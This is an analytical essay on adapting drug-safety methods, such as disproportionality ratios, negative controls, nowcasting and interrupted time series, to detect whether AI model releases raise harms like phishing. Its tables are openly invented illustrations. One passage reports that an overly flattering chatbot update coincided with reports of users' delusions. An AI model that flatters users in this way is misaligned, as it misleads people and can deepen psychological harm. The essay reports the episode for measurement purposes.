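Masking is one example of a more general problem. The ratio has no meaning until the analyst specifies the comparison group. These comparisons all use the same 60 phishing reports out of 300 about model A. The second row adds 2,000 invented reports about self-driving cars and facial recognition, none involving phishing, to show the effect of a broader background. The last row compares A with its previous version, which accounts for 200 of the reports in the "all other models" row.

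| Comparator | Phishing share | Model A's PRR |
|---|---|---|
| All other language models | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 2.0 |
| All other AI systems | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 4.0 |
| Other language models except B | 50 of 1,500 (3.3%) | 6.0 |
| Model B alone | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.7 |
| A's previous version | 30 of 200 (15%) | 1.3 |

Comparing a model with all AI systems is the easiest comparison to run and the least useful. Cars can't write emails, so any chatbot will stand out for phishing if the comparison group is full of cars. Drug analysts call this problem **confounding**, which occurs when something other than the product explains the difference. In the WHO database, Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of stroke with insulin, against 114 expected. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which itself causes strokes. Among reports that mentioned diabetes, only 81 were of stroke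 with insulin, against 166 expected.

Comparing a drug with others that doctors prescribe for the same illness reduces this problem. In an example from Duggirala and colleagues, doctors used propylthiouracil and methimazole interchangeably for more than 60 years to treat an overactive thyroid in children. Reports of severe liver injury were strongly disproportionate for propylthiouracil but not for methimazole. Because the two drugs went to similar patients for the same reason, the patients' illness was unlikely to explain the difference, and doctors now use propylthiouracil in far fewer patients.

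For phishing, the equivalent is the set of models a fraudster might choose instead. These are general-purpose chatbots and open-weight models that write fluently in the victims' language, not specialised systems for coding or medical images.

A narrow comparison can hide a harm if the remaining products also cause it. Fusaroli and colleagues looked at anaemia with tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia. Compared with the whole database, there were 70 reports and 23 expected. Among leukaemia patients only, there were 33 reports and 36 expected. The signal vanished partly because other leukaemia drugs are also linked to anaemia. In the table, model A likewise looks harmless when compared only with model B, which is worse.

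To assess a new release, a regulator would most naturally compare it with the previous version. The two usually have the same provider, similar names and many of the same users, so people should report incidents in mostly similar ways. But the two versions' reports come from different months, and a general rise in phishing between them would make the new version look more harmful. Comparing successive versions of a rival's model over the same months helps to show whether that happened. Also, if both versions of A write equally good phishing emails, the PRR will be 1 however many people they harm.

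An AI incident database can't be used to compare AI with older technology, such as human-written emails, because it has no reports about older technology. Police or bank records could support a different calculation, with AI-written emails in the top row, human-written ones in the bottom row, and large losses in place of phishing. That would indicate whether victims of AI-written emails lose large sums more often than victims of human-written ones, but not which model was responsible.

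Analysts can also split the reports into groups and calculate the ratio in each. The European Medicines Agency reports that examining each group's result separately works better than averaging across groups, and that age and country are the most useful divisions. The benefits of splitting may disappear in small databases. For AI, the obvious ways to divide reports are by country and month of use, because models become available in different places at different times.

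Some ways of dividing reports can hide a real harm. Fusaroli and colleagues found 359 reports of heart failure with pembrolizumab, a cancer drug known to harm the heart, against 152 expected. When they kept only serious reports, they found 261 against 291 expected. Patients on this drug are frail, so reports about them tend to count as serious whatever the reaction. These many unrelated reports inflate the drug's total and raise the expected count. Someone analyzing AI incidents could make the same mistake by keeping only those that reached the national news. Almost any incident involving a famous model gets into the news, so this would understate phishing's share of that model's incidents.

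### What an AI incident database can support

The AI incident studies described earlier, by Mengesha and colleagues and by Abraham and colleagues, analysed trends over time. Disproportionality screening would need less outside information, but today's public databases are too small to support much of it.

Suppose that 24 of the AI Incident Database's 1,200 or so incidents name a particular model and 60 involve a particular harm. The expected overlap is 1.2 incidents. The lower limit of the IC would pass 0 only if there were at least five, more than four times the expected number. If the model doubled the share of incidents involving that harm, the database would contain five or more such incidents only about one time in ten, so the lack of a signal in a database of this size is almost no evidence that a model isn't raising harm.

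The database also holds more than four reports for each incident on average, while the formulas assume that reports are independent. Related reports can make a harm look more common than it is. In the WHO data, docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, had 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, when 101 were expected. Fusaroli and colleagues found that 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, a combination almost unknown elsewhere, and concluded that they probably came from a single lawsuit. Without them, there were 67 reports when 97 were expected. AI analysts should count incidents instead of news stories, and check whether a batch of complaints came from one law firm or campaign.

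Reports that name several products can also make the wrong one stand out. Hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug, has more reports of cough than expected because patients often take it with another kind of drug that causes coughing. The excess goes away when analysts leave out reports that mention the other drugs. In the dating-app fraud that Anthropic described, one model wrote the messages and another edited the pictures. If reports listed both, the picture editor would soon stand out for romance fraud, even though no victim lost money because of the edited pictures alone.

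Whether a signal appears also depends on how broadly the regulator defines the harm. For tisagenlecleucel, a search for the exact term "respiratory tract infection" found three reports against two expected, while a wider search that included pneumonia and sinusitis found 109 against 83. For efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, there was no signal for the broad category of nerve damage, but there were ten reports of a specific kind of nerve inflammation against two expected. Neither broad nor narrow categories work in every case. For AI fraud, a regulator could screen reports under both the strict and the loose definition of phishing it chose beforehand, and look into a signal from either.

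A few detailed reports can matter more than any of these ratios. In 2009 the centre that runs the WHO database identified montelukast, an asthma drug, as a possible cause of sensitivity to sunlight, although reports of the problem have not been disproportionate (31 against 37 expected in the latest data). The centre had 16 cases from eight countries. In 15 of them montelukast was the only suspect, in four the problem went away when the patient stopped taking it, and in two of those four it came back when the patient started again. The AI counterpart might be five fraud cases in which a provider's logs contain the exact email used, which should not be dismissed because the PRR is 0.9.

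Published drug analyses often claim too much for these ratios. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a 2024 review, describes a surge of papers, several of which used disproportionality to infer cause, calculate how often a reaction occurs or rank drugs by risk, though it can't support any of these uses. In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a checklist called READUS-PV. It has 14 items to cover in any published analysis and four more for the abstract, according to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. The checklist covers how to report an analysis, not how to do one, and a commentary, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, calls its effect on false positives speculative.

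An AI regulator should still adopt something like it from the start. Five defensible comparators and two definitions of phishing give ten possible PRRs, even before anyone picks a threshold, and a provider and its critics would each find one that supported their position. Publishing the comparator, definition and threshold before the analysis, and all the results afterward, removes most of that freedom to choose.

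### Why a ratio of shares cannot show that total harm rose

Since exposure cancels, so does the overall scale. Here are five versions of the original table.

| What happens | Model A's phishing reports | Other models' phishing reports | Total phishing reports | A's PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 of 300 | 200 of 2,000 | 260 | 2.0 |
| Every count halves | 30 of 150 | 100 of 1,000 | 130 | 2.0 |
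| Every count doubles | 120 of 600 | 400 of 4,000 | 520 | 2.0 |
| A's other reports fall by 100 | 60 of 200 | 200 of 2,000 | 260 | 3.0 |
| Fraudsters behind 50 reports switch to A | 110 of 350 | 150 of 1,950 | 260 | 4.1 |

The number of phishing reports can halve or double without changing the ratio. It can also stay the same while the ratio rises by half, as in the fourth row, where people stop reporting something unrelated. This could happen if the provider of model A fixed a fault that made it give dangerous medical advice. The fix would make the screen rank model A as a worse phishing problem than before, even though its phishing record hadn't changed.

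The last row is the case a regulator is most likely to see after a release. The new model is cheaper or writes better, so some fraudsters switch to it from other models. The PRR doubles, which correctly indicates that fraudsters now favour model A, but the number of phishing reports stays at 260. To find out whether the release added victims, a regulator would need to count all phishing over time, whether fraudsters used model A, another model or none.

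## Checking whether reporting changed instead of harm

Counting all phishing over time avoids the problem of fraudsters switching between models. But the number of reports can also rise because more people report, which will probably happen in the months after a release. Drug regulators have studied several ways this happens, and most have a counterpart in AI and can be at least partly checked for.

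### How harms drop out before they reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through to appear in a public database. The second, attribution, covers only whether someone recognises that AI was involved, not which model it was. The numbers here are invented.

| Stage | What has to happen for phishing | Share that passes | Cases left of 100,000 | Another harm that often drops out here |
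|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The victim notices the fraud | 80% | 80,000 | Unfair rejection by hiring software |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI wrote the email | 10% | 8,000 | Scam adverts made with an unknown tool |
| Recording | Someone makes and keeps a record | 50% | 4,000 | Harmful chats that the user deletes |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 25% | 1,000 | Attacks that companies handle privately |
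| Capture | The database picks up the report | 5% | 50 | Incidents covered only in local languages |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 80% | 40 | Gradual harm with no single event |

Only 0.04% of the harms reach the database, although four of the six stages let through a quarter or more. Changes in the rates at each stage also multiply. Suppose that after a much-discussed release, people recognise AI in 20% of cases instead of 10%, disclosure rises from 25% to 30%, and capture rises from 5% to 7.5%. The same 100,000 harms would then produce 144 reports, 3.6 times as many as before.

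Some of these losses are visible in the real databases. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that news reports about scams on Facebook implicate Meta, its owner, but leave out the tools used to make them. Jiao and colleagues compiled incidents involving children, but none includes a child's own account, because each became known only when a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform came forward.

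When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. If a few of them became interested in phishing, the number of phishing reports could rise noticeably with no change in harm.

### When under-reporting distorts a trend

The best evidence on how many side effects go unreported to drug databases comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in those studies looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Within that range, 60 reports could mean anywhere from 333 to 3,000 harms.

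Even serious harm often goes unreported. In 19 of the studies, which looked at particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin, were reported to the national programme. An Australian hospital, by contrast, reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Because reporting varies so much even among severe drug reactions, a regulator can't take a multiplier for unreported cases from drug safety and apply it to phishing.

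It may not need one, because a stable propensity cancels when analysts compare two periods. What matters is how far propensity has changed:

**change in reports = change in harm × (reporting propensity after / reporting propensity before)**

When few harms are reported, a small change in under-reporting has a large effect on the number of reports. If under-reporting falls from 94% to 88%, the share of harms reported doubles from 6% to 12%, so the number of reports doubles with no change in harm.

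Trends in reports are a reasonable guide to how a familiar harm changes over several years, but a poor one around a model's release. Mengesha and colleagues attach probabilities to their categories, but their simulation draws the errors in the two periods independently, so it allows for random error but not for a bias that raises the later period's figures. They also acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a period, which a few weeks of heavy media coverage might produce.

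A regulator can check whether people's propensity to report has changed by surveying a random sample before the model's release and another afterwards. Each survey would ask people whether they had lost money to phishing and whether they had reported it. The samples must be large, because even a survey that found 200 victims, 20 of whom had reported, would put the propensity at 10%, give or take four points.

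### Whether reports peak after a launch

In 1984 J.C.P. Weber described how British reports of suspected side effects from a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose until about the end of the drugs' second year on the market and then fell. Many later writers treated this "Weber effect" as a general rule. If it held for AI, a new model would seem to become more dangerous and then safer, regardless of how much harm it actually caused.

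The Weber effect, in which reports peak around the second year after approval and then decline, mostly doesn't hold for recent drugs. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, followed 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010, using 334,984 reports. Typically, reports rose for about nine months and then stayed roughly level. Of the 42 drugs the team could test for a decline after the second year, only six showed a statistically significant one. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of EU reports, found the peak for one of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

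Weber's original account was also narrower than the rule, because he attributed the decline to mild reactions and said doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate. His data came from a time when doctors were supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for two years under British guidelines, so the pattern may have reflected those guidelines.

Hoffman and colleagues had no usage figures, so they could not calculate reports per patient. If the number of patients doubled while the number of reports stayed level, reports per patient halved. Their result rules out a general peak in the number of reports, but people may still have become less willing to report.

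As part of an official push in Japan, manufacturers' representatives visit hospitals regularly during a drug's first six months to collect reports of side effects. Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, studied five drugs and found that side-effect reports for three of them peaked in that period. The study could not compare them with drugs that had no visits, because nearly all new drugs get them. A regulator that asked banks to look out for a new AI model would probably create a similar peak in reports.

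The regulator can compare versions at the same age, such as the new version's first three months against the previous version's first three. This removes the usual effect of a launch on reporting, but it won't help if one launch got much more attention than the other. Following Weber's own observation, the regulator should also look at large losses separately, because a rise confined to trivial complaints is more likely to come from a change in reporting.

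### Reports that publicity produces

Before French regulators issued a safety alert about pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, the national database had no reports of heart-valve disease with it. Afterwards the database received 63, five of which concerned cases from before the alert. Pergolide does damage heart valves, so in this case publicity mainly helped people recognise a harm they had been missing.

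Larger studies found no such general effect. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reports before and after FDA alerts. As a control, it made the same comparison around a "sham alert", a date five quarters before the real one on which nothing had happened. Among the 43 drugs with enough data for both, total reports rose over the two quarters after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* covered 31 drugs and found that reports rose after an alert for 11 and fell or stayed level for 20.

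These results are less reassuring for new AI models than they look. To study a specific side effect, Hoffman's team required at least five reports of it in both the quarter of the alert and the quarter before, which excludes cases like pergolide, where there were none. The sham dates also biased the comparison. Over the longer, four-quarter comparison, reports of the specific side effect rose by at least half after 33 of 61 sham alerts but after only 17 real ones. The four quarters after a sham alert are the four just before the real one, when reports may have been climbing because a problem was emerging. Doctors may also have prescribed less after the real alert, which would hide any increase in willingness to report. Most of the team worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analysed the FDA's database and so had an interest in the data being sound.

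The effect also depends on how many reports already exist. If a television programme prompts 20 extra reports about a model, the total rises by 4% if the model already had 500, but fivefold if it was released last month and had only five.

Publicity about one product can increase reports about a related one. In *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues found a strong overall link in the FDA's data between heart failure and pioglitazone, a diabetes drug. When they tested month by month, the link was significant only in a few short spikes, which they attribute to concern about a related drug, rosiglitazone. Rosiglitazone's link with heart attacks was significant in nearly every period. A regulator could run the same test on reports about AI models, since a harm that people report only in the weeks after a news story is more likely to reflect publicity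 than one they report steadily.

Splitting reports by who sent them also helps. After a study in November 2000 linked the painkiller rofecoxib to heart problems, reports from doctors stayed level while reports from lawyers grew substantially. For phishing, a headline should affect reports from bank staff who record every claim less than it affects reports from the public.

### Adjusting for media attention

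To adjust for publicity, analysts can count news stories about AI fraud each month and include the count in their statistical model as a covariate, a variable whose influence the model estimates and removes.

Suppose coverage rises from 10 stories a month to 40 when a model comes out, and reports rise from 20 to 60. If earlier data show that reports grow with the square root of coverage, the fourfold rise in stories explains a doubling of reports. Reports tripled, so a 1.5-fold rise (3 / 2) remains unexplained.

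This adjustment can hide real harm, because harm also produces coverage. If phishing losses really tripled and half of the new stories were about the victims, the adjustment would still give 1.5 and wrongly attribute half of the threefold ratio to press coverage. Analysts can reduce this error by counting only stories that the losses couldn't have prompted, such as reviews of the new model. They should publish the results with and without the adjustment, because a large gap means the conclusion depends on why journalists were writing.

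The number of reports attached to each entry in the AI Incident Database isn't a good measure of how much attention the incident received. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that one prolific submitter often adds many reports about the same incident.

### Negative controls

A **negative control** is a harm that the model could not have affected but that people report through the same channels. If reports of it rise too, reporting has probably changed.

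Card skimming, in which criminals copy bank cards at tampered cash machines, is a reasonable control for phishing because a language model doesn't help much with it. Suppose police receive 20 phishing reports a month before the release and 60 after, while skimming reports go from 40 to 80. Dividing one change by the other gives

(60 / 20) / (80 / 40) = 3 / 2 = 1.5

Because the counts are small, the 95% interval for the corrected figure is wide, from about 0.8 to 2.8, and is compatible with no rise in harm.

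Skimming reports would rise after a new police hotline opened, but not after headlines about AI that make people suspicious only of emails. A better control for the effect of those headlines is phishing that happened before the model's release. If victims start reporting in June emails they received in January, a model released in May can't be responsible for those emails, and the number of such late reports gives some idea of how much publicity is adding. The five early pergolide cases are the drug equivalent. The regulator should choose its controls before seeing the data, because someone looking for a harm that rose, or one that didn't, will usually find it.

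### Duplicates

When Maciejewski and colleagues examined the FDA database, it held 8.7 million reports but only 7.1 million cases, because many reports were updates to earlier ones. They also found 61,780 entries, almost 1%, that matched another entry on drug, reaction, date, age and sex.

The usual remedy is to keep one version of each case, though researchers disagree about which. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) kept the most recent, while Hoffman's study of alerts kept the earliest. Analysts tracking changes over time would do best to take the details from the latest version and the date from the first report, so that an update doesn't move an old case into a new month.

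News databases have a worse problem because they can count the same incident more than once. The OECD monitor groups stories in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears weeks after an incident can become a separate entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots and self-harm, they found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles on the topic, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Famous incidents attract the most follow-up stories, so duplication will tend to be highest for the model with the most press coverage.

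Reports of the same phishing incident rarely share a case number. Analysts can match them on the date, the amount lost and the web address in the email, and have a person check the near matches.

### Delays and dates

Sorting cases by the date of the harm or of the model's use, instead of the report date, keeps late reports about old harms from looking like a new problem. But event dates can also be wrong. In the FDA's data, Maciejewski and colleagues found spikes on the first day of every month and a larger one on 1 January, presumably because people who don't remember the day enter the first. A model released on 1 January would therefore appear to have caused harm immediately. Monthly totals remove the smaller spikes, but analysts need to treat the month as unknown for cases dated 1 January unless something else confirms the date.

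Sorting reports by the date of the harm also leaves recent months incomplete, because some of their reports haven't arrived. **Nowcasting** corrects for this by dividing each month's count by the share of its reports that would normally have arrived by now. Suppose 40% of reports arrive in the month of the harm, 70% by the end of the next month, 90% by the end of the third and all of them by the end of the fourth. At the end of June, the figures might look like this.

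| Month of harm | Reports so far | Share normally in by now | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| April | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| May | 42 | 70% | 60 |
| June | 28 | 40% | 70 |

The raw counts fall by almost half, while the corrected counts rise by 40%. June's corrected estimate is the least certain. Chance variation in its 28 reports alone gives it a range of about 47 to 101.

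Nowcasting assumes that reporting delays haven't changed, but a launch can change them. For all five drugs that Matsuda and colleagues studied, a larger share of reports reached the manufacturer within two weeks of the reaction during the first six months after launch than during the next six. If a model came out in June and publicity led people to report 56% of cases within a month instead of 40%, then 50 harms would produce 28 reports in that time, and nowcasting that still assumed 40% would estimate 70 harms. A regulator couldn't tell this from a real increase using the June data alone. By the end of September, June's reports should be complete, and the total will be nearer 50 if only the delays changed and nearer 70 if harm rose. A regulator that can't wait should at least calculate the estimate with both the old and the faster delay patterns.

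### New forms, rules and channels

German reports of adverse reactions to drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder rose between 2017 and 2018. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, which covers 2013 to 2022, attributes this mainly to a rule that made companies forward non-serious reports to the EU database. Most of the extra reports came from consumers and were non-serious, as one would expect if the rule was responsible. Reports then fell between 2021 and 2022, possibly because people were busy reporting reactions to Covid vaccines. A major AI scandal could similarly reduce reports of phishing by drawing attention away from it.

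Reporting instructions also affect what gets reported. In about 5% of reports in the FDA's database, the illness the drug was taken for is wrongly listed as a side effect. The number of these errors grew every year until 2011, then dropped suddenly after the FDA published a reminder on how to tell the two apart.

AI incident data have had similar breaks. The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, and *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the drop to limits on data collection, not a decline in incidents. Booth cites an eightfold rise since 2022 in reports of people using AI maliciously. Unless the database's editors have since added the missing reports, some of that rise comes from starting the comparison in a year with incomplete data.

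Company figures can jump for similar reasons. OpenAI removed a feature called "discoverable links" in 2024, and the resulting bulk deletions made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded these deletions from their incident index. Including them would have made a product decision look like a surge in misuse followed by a sharp improvement.

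The best way to avoid mistaking a change in reporting for a change in harm is to keep a public, dated log of every change to a form, rule, data source or search term. When the FBI began counting complaints that mention AI, for example, it had no earlier figures to compare with. A regulator that has to change its form can send the old and new versions to random halves of reporters for a few months and measure the difference in what they report. It should avoid changing the form in the month a major model comes out.

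### Comparing sources with different incentives

A victim may not go to the police but will usually tell the bank, because the bank might refund the money. That incentive doesn't depend much on news coverage. If bank claims, police complaints and news stories all rise, harm has probably risen, but if only news stories rise, publicity is the better explanation. A more generous refund policy would also bring in more bank claims, even if harm hadn't changed.

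Sources must also be independent, and many are not. The World Health Organization's database is not an independent check on American and European drug data, because its 40 million reports include those from the FDA and EU databases, as *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) notes. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on largely the same news. Agreement between those two shows little, because they share a bias towards large, English-speaking companies, which *Whose Risks Count?* (a 2026 study of 1,901 AI incidents) lists among its limitations.

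Regulators can directly measure a change in how likely victims are to report by comparing two independent sources. Suppose banks record 500 phishing losses in the month before a release, and 50 of those victims (10%) also went to the police. In the month after, banks again record 500 losses, and 90 of those victims (18%) went to the police. Victims have become 1.8 times as likely to tell the police, so if police reports tripled, harm rose to about 3 / 1.8 = 1.7 times its earlier level. Banks would need to share enough detail to match their cases to police reports, and the estimate is only right if reporting to the police changed by the same factor among victims who don't tell their bank.

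Allowing for sampling error in the two shares, the propensity to report rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5, and harm by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.3. In this example, however, the banks' own count stayed at 500, which suggests that harm did not rise. The regulator would have to find out why the two estimates disagree before blaming the model. The new victims may use banks outside the scheme, or publicity may have had the most effect on people who never contact their bank.

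## Testing whether harm changed when a model was released

Suppose a regulator trusts its monthly count of phishing reports after those checks. It still has to work out whether the count changed more when a particular model was released than it would have otherwise. The standard method is the **interrupted time series**, which compares the level and trend of a series before and after a dated event. Public health researchers use it for events that reach a whole population at once, such as a new law or vaccine programme.

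### The model and its terms

The usual version for counts is

**log(expected reports) = baseline + trend × month + step × after + slope change × months since release + log(exposure)**

"After" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. Because the equation works in logarithms, small coefficients are roughly percentage changes.

| Term | What it measures | Invented value | What that value means |
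|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Level at the start of the series | Sets the scale | |
| Trend | Monthly growth before the release | 0.01 | Reports grow by 1% a month |
| Step | Sudden change at the release | 0.10 | Reports jump by about 10% |
| Slope change | Extra monthly growth after the release | 0.02 | Growth goes from 1% to 3% a month |
| Exposure | Number of people at risk | Fixed | Twice as many people, twice as many expected reports |

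With these values, the expected count six months after the release is e^(0.10 + 0.02 × 6) ≈ 1.25 times the count projected from the old trend. Plotting the actual counts beside that projection, as *Paediatric outpatient antibiotic utilization patterns and use of healthcare services* (2026) does for the start of the Covid pandemic, lets readers judge the gap.

For phishing, a sensible exposure is the number of adults with an email account. The step then measures the change in reports per person, whichever tool the fraudsters used. Use of the new model can't be the exposure, because it was zero before the release and zero has no logarithm.

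Analysts should decide what shape of effect they expect before they look at the data. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) calls this essential, "yet often omitted". The drug-safety study *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* specified an immediate step in advance and treated a gradual change as a secondary question. For AI, a new version that replaces the old one overnight in a popular app could plausibly cause a step. An open-weight model that fraudsters have to find, download and adapt is more likely to change the slope of the trend. Analysts who try a step, a slope change and several delays, then report the best fit, are more likely to find an effect that isn't there.

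### Getting the uncertainty right

The simplest model for counts, the Poisson, assumes that the variance of a count equals its average. If police expect 16,000 phishing reports a month, the standard deviation would be √16,000, or about 126, which is under 1% of the average. Real counts vary more than this, which is called overdispersion, because fraud comes in campaigns. If the true standard deviation is 10% of the average, a Poisson analysis comparing the 12 months before a release with the 12 months after would find a statistically significant change about 88% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

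There are two common remedies when counts vary more than the Poisson model assumes. The drug-safety study widened its standard errors by a factor estimated from the data. *Volume and Structure of Maxillofacial Trauma Before, During, and After COVID-19 Restrictions* (2026) uses a negative binomial model, which has an extra term for the additional variation. The paper's counts varied 1.76 times as much as the Poisson model assumes.

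A bad month also tends to follow a bad month, so 24 months of data contain less information than 24 independent observations would. If a share ρ of each month's deviation carries over to the next, the standard error of an average grows by a factor of about

√[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

If the correlation between one month's error and the next (ρ) is 0.5, the true standard error is about 1.7 times what an ordinary regression reports. Analysts can handle this autocorrelation by removing the carried-over part from each month before fitting the model (the Prais-Winsten method), by correcting the standard errors after fitting (Newey-West), or by including the carry-over in the model itself. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches in 20 simulated scenarios and favoured Prais-Winsten. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series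 studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) applied six methods to 190 published series. Because several methods are defensible, a regulator should name its method in advance.

Seasonal patterns are easier to adjust for. Analysts add pairs of sine and cosine waves to the equation, typically one repeating yearly and another every six months. *The impact of COVID-19 pandemic on reported tuberculosis incidence and mortality* made this adjustment first, with a plan to correct for autocorrelation only if some remained. The waves can separate the effect of a release from a seasonal change only if the data include the same season in an earlier year.

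### Tests on AI harms so far

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, ran the most direct test. They checked whether two weekly counts changed when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. These were the number of internet addresses that people had reported as malicious and the number of reports of cryptocurrency scams.

Weekly reports of malicious addresses jumped by 1.12 million at the launch, about a quarter of their level at the time. Weekly scam reports jumped by 722, about three-quarters of their level. Both increases were highly statistically significant in the main analysis.

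The scam result became much weaker when the researchers allowed for autocorrelation and the price of Bitcoin. The estimated jump barely changed, at 700, but its standard error rose from 155 to 328 and its p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.033. The increase in the scam trend after the launch was no longer significant. The carry-over from one week to the next was 0.65. At that value, the formula above gives a standard error about 2.2 times as large, close to the observed ratio of 2.1.

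I doubt ChatGPT caused most of either jump, because fraudsters would have had to change how they worked almost immediately after the launch. The malicious-address series starts in January 2022, so it has no earlier December to compare with the one after the launch. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed 19 days before ChatGPT came out, which presumably attracted fraudsters offering to recover people's lost money. Luu and Samuel note that a control series would help rule out other explanations, but they didn't use one, and they advise caution about causation.

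In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts to a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They listed 12 major OpenAI releases in advance and let the trend in each topic change only on those dates. They repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a change only if it appeared in at least half of them. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about emotional attachment to it both began to rise when OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

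Fixing the dates beforehand stops analysts from picking a convenient one, but it also means the statistical model can place a change only at a release. With twelve evenly spaced releases in three years, every day would be within about six weeks of one. The team makes no formal causal claim and points out that related features launched around the same time, including ChatGPT's memory in April 2024. The study measures what people post about rather than harm. A fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship also described a positive effect, and the rise was in these topics' share of all posts, which can grow because people post less about other things.

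### Why a release is a hard event to test

Possible causes of a rise in harm tend to occur at the same time. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports of psychological harm, with onsets concentrated between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released the overly flattering update to GPT-4o and also let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. Both changes could plausibly reinforce delusions, and use was growing as well. Monthly counts of reports can't separate the effects of two changes that the same company made in the same month.

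A change in harm is harder to trace to one model when several companies release models close together. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of discussions on cybercrime forums, found that topics shifted after ChatGPT's release and around the releases of Claude 2, Llama 1 and Google's Bard. Those three came out within a few months of each other in 2023, so the timing could not show which model mattered. Tools other than AI can also be responsible. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that scam texts designed to start a conversation rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots became widely available but ready-made phishing kits were also becoming easier to get.

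People also adopt models gradually. If a model raises a harm steadily over a year until it is 20% higher, the average rise over that year is only about 10%. A longer study period gives the effect time to appear, but more models will be released during it. Open-weight models are harder to test this way, because people may retrain them for fraud long after the original release.

Some updates have no public date. A regulator that doesn't know about an update may fit a step change in the wrong month or leave it out. Only the provider can supply a full list of update dates.

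### Designs that help

The table sets out designs that deal with some of these problems, and whether anyone appears to have used them on an AI harm.

| Design | Comparison | Main weakness for phishing | Used on an AI harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control series | The harm and a similar one the model can't affect | News may affect the two differently | Yes, deepfake pornography |
| Staggered access | Places or groups that got the model early and late | Fraudsters and victims often live in different countries | None found |
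| Service ban | A place that blocks the model and places that don't | Users get round the block | None found; coding output only |
| Outage | Periods with and without the service | Fraudsters can write messages in advance | None found |
| Retirement | Before and after a model's withdrawal | Fraudsters switch to another model | Users' reactions only |
| Placebo dates | The release and dates when nothing happened | Few quiet dates exist | One close relative, a backdated event |

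Companies often release a product in some countries before others, so regulators can compare how complaints change in the two groups, a method called **difference-in-differences**. Suppose complaints that a chatbot encouraged self-harm rise from 200 to 300 a month in countries that have a new version, and from 100 to 120 in countries still waiting for it. The estimated effect of the new version is (300 / 200) / (120 / 100) = 1.25, or a 25% rise in complaints. The method is the same as in the card-skimming check, except that it compares countries instead of harms. It assumes that without the new version, complaints would have grown at the same rate in both groups.

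The design works well for self-harm, because the user and the victim are the same person, but poorly for phishing, because a gang in a country with the model can defraud people in a country without it.

Official access is also a poor guide to actual use. According to *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), about 22% of scientific preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT in their abstracts in August 2023, compared with 11% from countries where it was legally available. The classifier used to detect ChatGPT may have picked up other language models too. But fraudsters are probably at least as good as scientists at getting around a block, so a regulator that used China as its "no ChatGPT" group could have chosen the group that used it more.

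Italy blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and economists quickly treated the ban as a natural experiment, an event that separates people into groups much as a trial would. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares programmers' output on the four working days before the ban with their output on the four working days after the following weekend. Such a short window leaves little time for other events to affect the results, but it would be far too short for studying phishing, where victims may take weeks to report a loss.

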